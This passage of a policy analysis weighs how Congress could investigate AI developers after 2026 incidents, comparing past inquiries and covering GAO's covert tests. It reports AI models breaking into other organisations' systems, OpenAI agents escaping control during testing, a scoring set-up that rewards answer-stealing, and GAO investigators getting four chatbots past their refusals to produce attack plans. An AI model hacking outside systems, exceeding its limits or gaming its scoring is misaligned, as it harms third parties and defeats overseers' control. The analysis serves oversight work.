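The 9/11 Commission had the broadest access. It subpoenaed the FAA, the Defense Department and New York City, and settled all three disputes without going to court, according to ABC17 News' *September 11 Commission Fast Facts*. One member, Slade Gorton, said the commission got everything it asked for, but "always after a lot of resistance". Its five Republican and five Democratic members agreed on the report without dissent. Like an accident board, the commission did not try to assign individual blame. Congress passed the main resulting law within five months of the report.

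The Boeing inquiry is the closest precedent for an investigation of an AI developer, because House staff had to work out why a complex product behaved in a way its users did not expect. The two crashes killed 346 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and most pilots did not know about it. The staff found that Boeing had withheld the results of a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault. Federal guidelines assume pilots need four seconds, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

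Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. Three months after that report, Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks and told the FAA to revise its oversight. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, notes that the law also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had told the FAA to speed up certification. The new law did not end the practice of letting Boeing's employees certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, although some had expected it to, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.

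Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who chaired the tobacco hearing on 14 April 1994, declared that "the old rules are out", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, but those rules lasted until 2009. The executives denied under oath that nicotine was addictive, and newspapers soon published internal company documents that contradicted them, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking*. Nautilus' *When Tobacco Execs Finally Admitted That Smoking Kills* reports that in 1998 several executives conceded that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused disease. They were testifying before the full House Commerce Committee, whose health subcommittee had held the 1994 hearing.

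It is hard to say how much the 1994 hearing contributed to the eventual law. A former commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO, Congress's audit office, that the agency had started to consider regulating tobacco in 1991. The FDA issued rules in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 2000 because Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. In July 2008 the House voted by more than three to one to grant that authority. The House Oversight Committee, which Waxman then chaired, presented the vote as a result of his long investigation. The Senate passed a version the following year. By then, states had used lawsuits and the industry's own documents to win a settlement worth more than $200 billion.

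The two sets of Facebook hearings differed mainly in their evidence. In 2018 Zuckerberg answered questions about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Many people remember those hearings for senators' mistakes about how Facebook worked. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers, and legislators asked much better questions. In 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it.

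The hearings may have influenced Facebook's conduct more than they influenced the law. The company paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram in September 2021, three days before one of its executives testified. Nvidia made a similar move the day before Jensen Huang's interview in 2026. Both companies were also under pressure from bad publicity. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 as a result of a separate FTC investigation, which had begun before Zuckerberg testified.

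The antitrust inquiry shows that a committee can gather excellent evidence and still fail to get its main bills enacted. Its report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), quoted emails in which Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram to neutralise a competitor. The Judiciary Committee approved six bills in 2021. Congress enacted only the least contentious parts, which raised filing fees for large mergers and let states keep their antitrust cases in the courts they chose. The FTC sued Facebook over the Instagram purchase and lost in 2025.

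### Why some inquiries led to laws

The inquiries that led quickly to major laws dealt with undisputed harms, such as the 346 deaths in the Boeing crashes. In the antitrust inquiry, by contrast, the companies could point to free or cheap services that people liked, and Republicans who agreed that the companies had too much power still rejected many of the Democrats' remedies. The 2026 break-ins did damage, but as far as is known they killed nobody, and the catastrophe that Coxon fears has not happened. An AI inquiry therefore starts with a weaker consensus than the Boeing inquiry did.

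Internal documents let investigators test what executives told them. They account for the difference between the Facebook hearings of 2018 and 2021, and leaks made the tobacco executives' denials much easier to refute. But documents alone do not produce a law. The antitrust committee had more than twice as many documents as the Boeing committee had pages, yet its inquiry did not lead to one. For AI developers, the most useful documents are probably the logs and staff messages that OpenAI has not given to Congress.

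It also helps to have an agency whose powers Congress can amend. In the Boeing law, Congress could direct the FAA to change procedures it already ran. The 2004 law reorganised existing agencies. With tobacco, Congress had a suitable agency but took years to agree to extend its authority. Baird points out that CAISI belongs to an institute that builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. Congress would have to give it new powers or create another body, and either would be harder than correcting a regulator's procedures.

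A willing majority matters most at the end of an inquiry, when its findings need votes. Democratic staff wrote the Boeing report, but the law grew out of bipartisan bills in the House and Senate, according to the committee's *House T&I and Senate Commerce Committee Leaders Applaud Passage* (2020). Congress attached it to a large spending bill that few members wanted to block. The prospects for tobacco regulation, by contrast, worsened when Democrats lost the House seven months after Waxman's hearing and he lost his chairmanship.

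In January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Those majorities are enough to investigate, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto what passes. Democrats also disagree about who should investigate. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the vote for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

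### Evidence beyond the famous cases

Five well-known cases can suggest what helps an inquiry, but they are a biased sample because they became well known by following disasters or making good television. Congressional committees hold more than a thousand hearings in a typical two-year term, and most are soon forgotten. Judging hearings only by the famous ones probably makes them look more effective than they are.

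It is also hard to know what would have happened without an inquiry, because a disaster that leads to an investigation also creates pressure for a law. Elias lists other inquiries into the 737 MAX, including those by an international panel of regulators, the Transportation Department's inspector general and a Senate committee. Congress might well have passed a similar law without the House report, though perhaps with less detail about Boeing's conduct.

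Researchers have studied congressional oversight more systematically, but mostly as a check on government, with much less research on how hearings change companies' conduct. The legal scholar Brian Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), found that problems at federal agencies were less likely to recur if a committee had held a hearing on them. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, in *Investigating the President* (2016), found that investigations of the executive branch lowered presidents' approval ratings and could influence policy. These results are evidence against the claim that oversight is always for show. But unlike companies, agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, so an inquiry into OpenAI may not have the same effect.

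### The objection that a commission delays action

A commission lets legislators appear to act while they postpone a decision. In AI, the delay could also make the findings out of date. Break-ins by models from three developers became public within three weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, and by late September OpenAI was holding back a newer model as unsafe to release. A commission that investigated those incidents for 20 months, as long as the 9/11 Commission took, would report on models that developers had long since replaced.

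Baird replies that the government should immediately require independent reviewers embedded in AI companies, as well as government safety reviews, without waiting for the commission to report. The commission would also consider what emergency action the government could take in the meantime. This is a good answer in principle, but embedded reviewers and mandatory safety reviews are among the most contested measures in the debate, and the White House has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Congress would have less need of a commission if it could agree on these measures now, and if it can't, it may create only the commission.

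Baird wanted work to begin in October so that the new Congress would be ready to legislate by spring 2027, but Congress does not appear to have created the commission by early December. If the new Congress created it in January, a first report would arrive in July at the earliest. A separate bipartisan proposal for a commission on AI and the economy allows seven months for an interim report, according to MeriTalk (2026).

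An earlier AI commission reduced the delay by issuing its recommendations in instalments. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair, and put some of its recommendations into defence legislation before the final report appeared in March 2021. Baird's commission could also report in instalments, starting with questions whose answers do not depend on the latest model, such as who must report an incident and who may examine the logs. It could leave test methods and compute thresholds, which go out of date much sooner, to an agency that can revise them.

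## Whether legislators know enough to investigate AI

A committee with subpoena power still has to understand the evidence it obtains. On 13 September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to know "the ins and outs" of the technology, Common Dreams reported. He concluded that any regulation would have to be a partnership with the industry. Johnson was talking about writing rules, but if he is right, Congress would also struggle to investigate the companies without their help.

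### The case that Congress cannot judge the answers

An investigator who knows too little about AI cannot tell a good answer from an evasion. Suppose a committee asks a developer how many times its models have broken into other organisations' systems, and the developer says three. That may be true of the test runs it searched, but a specialist would ask which runs those were, what the search looked for and what it could have missed. In July, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents, and no one could have told from that number alone that its search had missed a fourth. A committee that doesn't know to ask these questions has to accept the company's account, and the public may then mistake that account for an independent finding.

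Hiring experts is only a partial solution, because legislators still have to decide whom to believe when experts disagree, and many of the experts have ties to the developers.

Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, makes a similar case in the British magazine Prospect (2026). He compares AI with the financial derivatives that brought down banks in 2008 and that hardly anyone outside the banks understood. He also recalls three exchanges from 2018. Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business if its users didn't pay, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Another senator asked whether "emailing within WhatsApp" informed advertisers, although WhatsApp is a messaging service. Later that year Representative Steve King asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about offensive language on an iPhone, which Apple makes.

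Two of these exchanges are weaker evidence than they look. In the same round of questions, Hatch said that free websites get value from their users in other ways, so he probably knew the answer. The senator who asked about WhatsApp used the wrong word, but it was reasonable to ask whether Facebook used private messages to target advertising. King's question failed, though, because he asked the wrong company.

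Rusbridger also counts the legislators with relevant expertise, using figures from chatbots. ChatGPT named one of the 650 members of the House of Commons, and Claude named four members of the US Congress. Neither count is reliable, because a chatbot can overlook people and the answer depends on what counts as expertise, but the true number is probably still small. One legislator with clear expertise is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, is confident about judging energy technology but says he cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

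Even legislators who make no technical mistakes can learn little. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics for a discussion described in Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Members asked about AI-generated pornography, the technology's energy use and how a district could attract AI firms. One asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". These subjects suited a general discussion, but an investigation needs much narrower questions, each building on the last answer.

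### The comparison with medicine and aviation

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied to Johnson that by the same reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or aeroplanes. He added that members do not need a computer science degree to see that companies should be able to turn off an AI model that goes rogue.

Lieu is right that Congress has long overseen industries whose technology most members do not understand. The House staff who investigated the Boeing 737 MAX did not have to know how to design an aircraft to see that something was wrong when Boeing's test pilot took much longer to respond to a fault than the response time assumed in federal guidelines. But they could make that comparison only because the guidelines included a specific number. The Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board also employ engineers who can explain such numbers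 to Congress. In medicine, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration review trial data before a drug goes on sale.

Congress has no comparable regulator to consult about frontier AI, because CAISI depends on the developers' consent. Lieu's examples therefore show that legislators don't need to be experts if someone in government has the expertise and can see the evidence.

Rusbridger's essay also contains an argument against leaving the matter to experts. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl rejected "guardianship", his term for letting a small group of experts make decisions about nuclear weapons. He argued that experts are not necessarily good at moral and political judgements and may not be disinterested. AI developers have an interest in the outcome of any inquiry into their own conduct.

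Developers also have a limited understanding of their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". An inquiry may therefore never get a full explanation of why a model attacked a company, but it can still find out what the developer's staff saw, when they saw it and what they did next.

### What an inquiry into an incident needs

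Some of the work in an inquiry requires technical skill, and some mainly requires legal power or persistence. The table shows which is which for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

| What the inquiry needs | Legal power or persistence | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and transcripts | A subpoena or the company's consent, and an early demand to preserve the records | A lot, to reconstruct what the agents did and notice missing records |
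| Access to the model | Probably the developer's consent, because a congressional subpoena covers documents and testimony | A lot, to design tests that show how the model behaves |
| The design of the test | Documents on the instructions, network connections and scoring | A fair amount, to see what the set-up allowed or encouraged |
| Interviews with staff and executives | An oath, enough time and a willingness to repeat the question | Some, to follow up on technical decisions |
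| A standard of care (what a reasonably careful developer would have done) | Records from other developers, for comparison | Some, along with a political judgement about how much risk is acceptable |

Greg Casar's August letter to OpenAI included both kinds of question. He asked whether anyone had warned the company about the risk. A member with no technical training can ask that, and can put the same question to employees under oath if the company's answer seems incomplete.

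Casar also asked what instructions and scoring incentives the models had received. Scoring incentives are the rules by which a test or training run rewards a model. If a hacking test rewards only the correct answer, a model that steals the answer gets the same score as one that solves the problem. OpenAI could truthfully reply that it had told its models to solve the problem. A specialist would then ask whether the instructions prohibited attacks on outside systems, and whether a model would have lost points for such an attack.

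A third question, from Casar, was how often in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits. Congress might have to compel an answer, and someone with technical skill would then have to check it, because the total depends on what OpenAI counts as a limit, how much of the activity it recorded and how well it searched those records.

Legislators could not have forced OpenAI to answer Casar by knowing more about the technology. But their lack of expertise will matter more once committees can subpoena logs, because reading the logs will require skills like those of METR's specialists.

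Courts face the same difficulty in medical negligence cases, where jurors who are not doctors judge a doctor's decisions. Each side calls its own experts and questions the other side's. A committee could do the same by showing the developer's account to an independent evaluator and to engineers from a rival company, then asking the developer to respond to their criticisms. Members would still have to decide whom to believe, but they would at least hear where the experts disagreed.

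### Why Congress has so little expertise

Congress cut much of its own support staff in the decades after 1985. According to a 2017 report cited in R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), Congress cut its research service by 29% and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit office, by 41%. House committees lost half their employees, and Senate committees lost 20%.

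Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, has said that Congress needs to "dramatically increase" its base knowledge to legislate meaningfully. Meanwhile, six of the largest technology firms employ about 350 lobbyists, or two for every three members of Congress, according to Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes how the companies' lobbyists have been offering legislators draft AI bills. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

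Congress also spreads the expertise it has across many committees. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a 269-page AI bill that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. An inquiry into a single incident could also fall to several committees, because it may involve cybersecurity, consumer protection and national security at once.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

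Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide this kind of advice, and the office operated from 1974 to 1995. A board of six senators and six House members, split equally between the parties, set its policies. Committee chairs could request studies. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA's subjects included acid rain and the accuracy of polygraph tests.

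The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped the agency's staff at 143 for its last decade, but OTA relied heavily on contractors as well. *The OTA Legacy*, the agency's closing statement, distinguishes OTA's detailed technical studies from GAO's evaluations of government programmes and the Congressional Research Service's quick answers.

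Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and stopped funding OTA as part of a wider effort to shrink government. The office closed on 29 September. Ron Packard, the House Republican in charge of the spending bill, conceded that it had "done a good job" but argued that GAO, the research service and others could do the same work.

Critics also complained that OTA was slow, because a full study could take 18 months or more, and that it was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later replied that OTA had only judged that the technology would not work as claimed. A technical office that advised Congress on AI could expect similar accusations whenever its findings hurt a powerful company or a president's policy.

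OTA would have been an imperfect investigator. It studied technologies and set out options for Congress, and did not normally investigate whether a particular company had been careless. But the 1972 law, which Congress never repealed, lets OTA's board issue subpoenas by majority vote. The board has equal numbers from each party, so if every member voted, a majority would need votes from both parties. The law bars OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so the office might have to pay a contractor to test a frontier model.

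### The effort to revive it

On 29 October 2026 Obernolte and four Democrats, led by Mark Takano of California, introduced a bill to reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that any member could ask the office for technical help without the board's approval and would get a response within 14 days. The office could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. It would have to publish how many requests it had received and completed for each party.

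These changes answer some of the old complaints. A two-week deadline would make the office useful during an investigation. When OpenAI replied to Casar in August, for example, he could have asked the office which answers were incomplete and what to ask next. Reporting requests by party would make favouritism easier to spot, although people could still call a particular finding biased.

The bill provides no money. The most recent request was $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. That is less than a third of OTA's 1995 budget, even before adjusting for inflation. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left it out.

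Takano introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none advanced. The 2026 bill does not appear to have had a vote by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January. Its chances should improve under a Democratic majority. Congress could also reopen the office under the old law by funding it and appointing a board, but the bill's new deadline and other changes would not then apply.

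### Other sources of technical help

GAO took over some of OTA's work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a larger science and technology team with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. That would be about the size of OTA's permanent staff, but the team covers every field of science and technology. In May 2026, GAO began a study of how attackers and defenders use AI in cybersecurity, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*.

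GAO works for Congress, but the president nominates its head, who serves a 15-year term if the Senate confirms the nomination. In April 2026 an acting head presented the agency's budget request (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Long after President Trump leaves office, the choice of a permanent head could still affect how willing GAO is to examine AI companies.

Congressional offices can also take on technical fellows. The TechCongress fellowship places technologists with members and committees, where they can help draft questions and read the replies. Fellows cost Congress little and can start quickly, but their placements are temporary, so an office may lose its only specialist in the middle of an investigation.

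Members also get private briefings. In September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, planned a closed-door session for both parties, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The speakers were to be the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra could tell members what the investigators had seen and what remained unknown. But all three are known for taking the dangers of AI seriously, so a committee that wanted to test their views would also need to hear from sceptics.

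In November a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues say that after an incident, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and advise Congress. A caucus is informal and cannot issue subpoenas. If its main source is the company involved, it will have the problem that Johnson's critics want to avoid.

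A dedicated committee, such as the proposed House panel or Van Hollen's joint committee, could give members and staff time to learn about AI. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, led the push for the House panel, which would have subpoena power. Either committee would need to hire specialists, because a new committee with the same members would not know much more than the old ones.

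### GAO's tests of four AI products

GAO has shown that Congress can get some evidence without asking the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the agency to study how people could misuse commercial AI products. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies.

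The investigators randomly assigned two products to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four products resisted in some way, such as by refusing requests, but the investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

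GAO then checked the plans by doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting outside experts. It called them largely viable despite some mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one proposed date did not match any scheduled event and some maps were wrong. GAO's report, titled *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), withholds the prompts and does not identify which product gave which answers.

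The tests show that a determined user could get round the safeguards on these products, but they are weaker evidence of how much the products would help an attacker. GAO acknowledged that many of the details were already on the internet, but said that AI had produced in hours plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared its results with what someone could find without AI. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Its claim about weeks or months is therefore a judgement rather than a test result.

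GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the investigators had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the products. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. These are fair criticisms of the method, and an office with more experience testing AI models might have avoided these problems.

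All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, argued that it treats paid American accounts like the ones GAO used as lower risk, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards (Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). GAO could repeat the tests on the newer models to see how much has changed.

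### What Congress can find out for itself

GAO's earlier work on generative AI depended much more on the developers. For a 2024 assessment requested by Senators Gary Peters and Ed Markey, it drew on interviews with eight of them, according to Biometric Update. In 2026 its investigators could use the products as ordinary customers would, without a subpoena and without giving the companies a chance to prepare. The investigators did not need to know how to build a frontier model, because they could ask outside experts whether the products' answers would work.

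This method works only for products already available to the public. It would not have let GAO examine the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack or read the logs of the test. GAO's legal right to inspect records mainly covers federal agencies and organisations that receive federal money, so the agency usually cannot demand an AI developer's internal files.

Even in its own tests, GAO sometimes needed information that only the companies had. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. GAO completed the report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, several months after the tests, when newer models were already available.

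Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. She has said one of its first hearings will examine the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure, and that she is considering a requirement for more rigorous safety testing. She will also be well placed to take over Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI. She could use the committee's subpoena power to seek records that would explain why the two companies removed the investigators' chats.

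## Possible harms of investigating: less disclosure, political misuse and delay

An inquiry can do harm even if its staff understand the evidence. Companies may respond by disclosing less, officials may use the inquiry against people they dislike, and answering it takes up time that engineers could spend on other work.

Critics' best example of how investigations could discourage disclosure is a lawsuit in California. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its tests and creating a public nuisance. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. Bonta used that number in his complaint, along with incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

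### The incentive to keep quiet

Suppose a developer's engineer finds logs showing that a model broke into a small company's server, and nobody outside the developer knows. If the developer reports the break-in, it can expect demands for documents and lawsuits that quote its report. It can avoid both by saying nothing, unless someone finds out.

If reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million and exposure after a cover-up would cost $100 million, a developer that cared only about money would keep quiet if it put the chance of exposure below 10%. If investigations raised the cost of reporting to $30 million, that threshold would rise to 30%. The effect could also be much milder than a cover-up. Staff might search old logs less thoroughly, or lawyers might remove detail from incident reports.

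CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that no US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so they can often legally keep quiet about it. Public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and state laws require disclosure when personal data is stolen, but a test that went wrong may trigger neither duty.

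Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, argued for protecting candour in July, before the FTC had sent any demands. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports his view that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that reporting them would "automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". He was objecting to automatic punishment, and an investigator can ask questions without punishing anyone. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker prefers the model of product recalls, in which companies have reasons to disclose a defect and face credible consequences if they fail to act.

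Investigations also make exposure more likely, which gives developers a reason to disclose. In the example, a developer that saw a 40% chance of exposure would still report, even if reporting cost it $30 million. The effect on disclosure therefore depends largely on whom investigators question. Questioning only companies that have come forward teaches the others to stay silent, but a company gains much less by hiding an incident if every frontier developer gets the same questions. The FTC's first known demands for documents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had disclosed the most, though people at other companies have since received demands.

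Bonta's suit is a less clear case of punishing candour than it first appears. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. If so, the state is partly punishing a false assurance OpenAI gave before the disclosures. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

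OpenAI replied that it had commissioned an independent report and notified the affected organisations, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has had. OpenAI has a point about being singled out. Anthropic and Meta also had break-ins, and this was the first suit by any state over the attacks, according to The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

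### Protection for those who report

A duty to report makes silence an offence, which changes a developer's decision about whether to disclose. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, developers would have seven days from discovering dangerous activity to tell the Commerce Department. They could file an incomplete report in good faith and add to it later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A Senate bill described by Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, would instead have the FTC enforce disclosure rules. Companies might be warier of FTC enforcement because the agency can also sue them for deception.

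A reporting duty can also be too narrow. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting for models after their public release, which would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes the lack of information on how officials would check compliance or penalise a company that ignored the requirement.

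The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies an incentive to report cyber incidents. It generally bars regulators from basing enforcement on information they have only because a company reported it. If a company fails to report, officials can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors. Congress could copy this approach for AI, although a developer could still face a case built on other evidence, such as a victim's logs.

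Aviation gives individuals stronger protection. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report within 10 days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the accident board can still subpoena evidence after a crash. American aviation has thus combined no-blame reporting with compulsory investigation for decades.

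This would be harder to do for AI. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, so removing a name usually hides the source. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the details of an incident would often identify the company. A developer that could escape all liability by filing a report might also take more risks with its tests. It would be safer to keep the report itself out of court but let investigators use the underlying logs.

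Employees also need protection, because they may know about incidents their company has not reported. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let anyone submit an incident confidentially. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill drops an earlier proposal's whistleblower protections, so an employee who used the channel could lose their job. Anthropic's draft bill combines incident reporting with whistleblower protections, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

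### Disclosure after the October demands

Disclosure did not visibly fall after the FTC sent its demands on 14 October. On 18 November, two days after California sued, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards. The company conceded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and described a pause in training, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That autumn, Anthropic also told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form.

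This is weak evidence that investigations are harmless. Seven weeks is a short time, and outsiders can't count the incidents that companies didn't disclose. The companies also had other reasons to disclose. Outside researchers were looking for more incidents, the White House wanted reports, and Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares.

Even before October, developers often announced break-ins weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, The Standard reported. The critics' argument depends on voluntary disclosure having worked well enough to be worth protecting, and the record only partly supports that.

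### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials can also use their powers to punish a company for its views. Critics of the Trump administration say it did this to Anthropic in March 2026, when the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The designation was a procurement decision, not an investigation, but it shows how much damage a government can do to a developer it is in dispute with, and how hard it is to prove the motive.

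The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had never publicly applied that label to a US company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars.

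The government said that it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, and that the restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. Anthropic said the government was retaliating for the company's public statements on AI safety. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which disagreed.

In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic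 Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have answered by early December, so the second designation remains in force.

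The appeals court's reasoning could make developers more guarded with investigators. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused tasks for government users and that Anthropic could change the model through training. Safety investigators would ask about both, so developers now have some reason to fear that their answers to one agency will help another exclude them.

### Media Matters and the limit on retaliation

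The First Amendment forbids officials from investigating people as punishment for their speech. A person who sues must normally show that the speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was the reason for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

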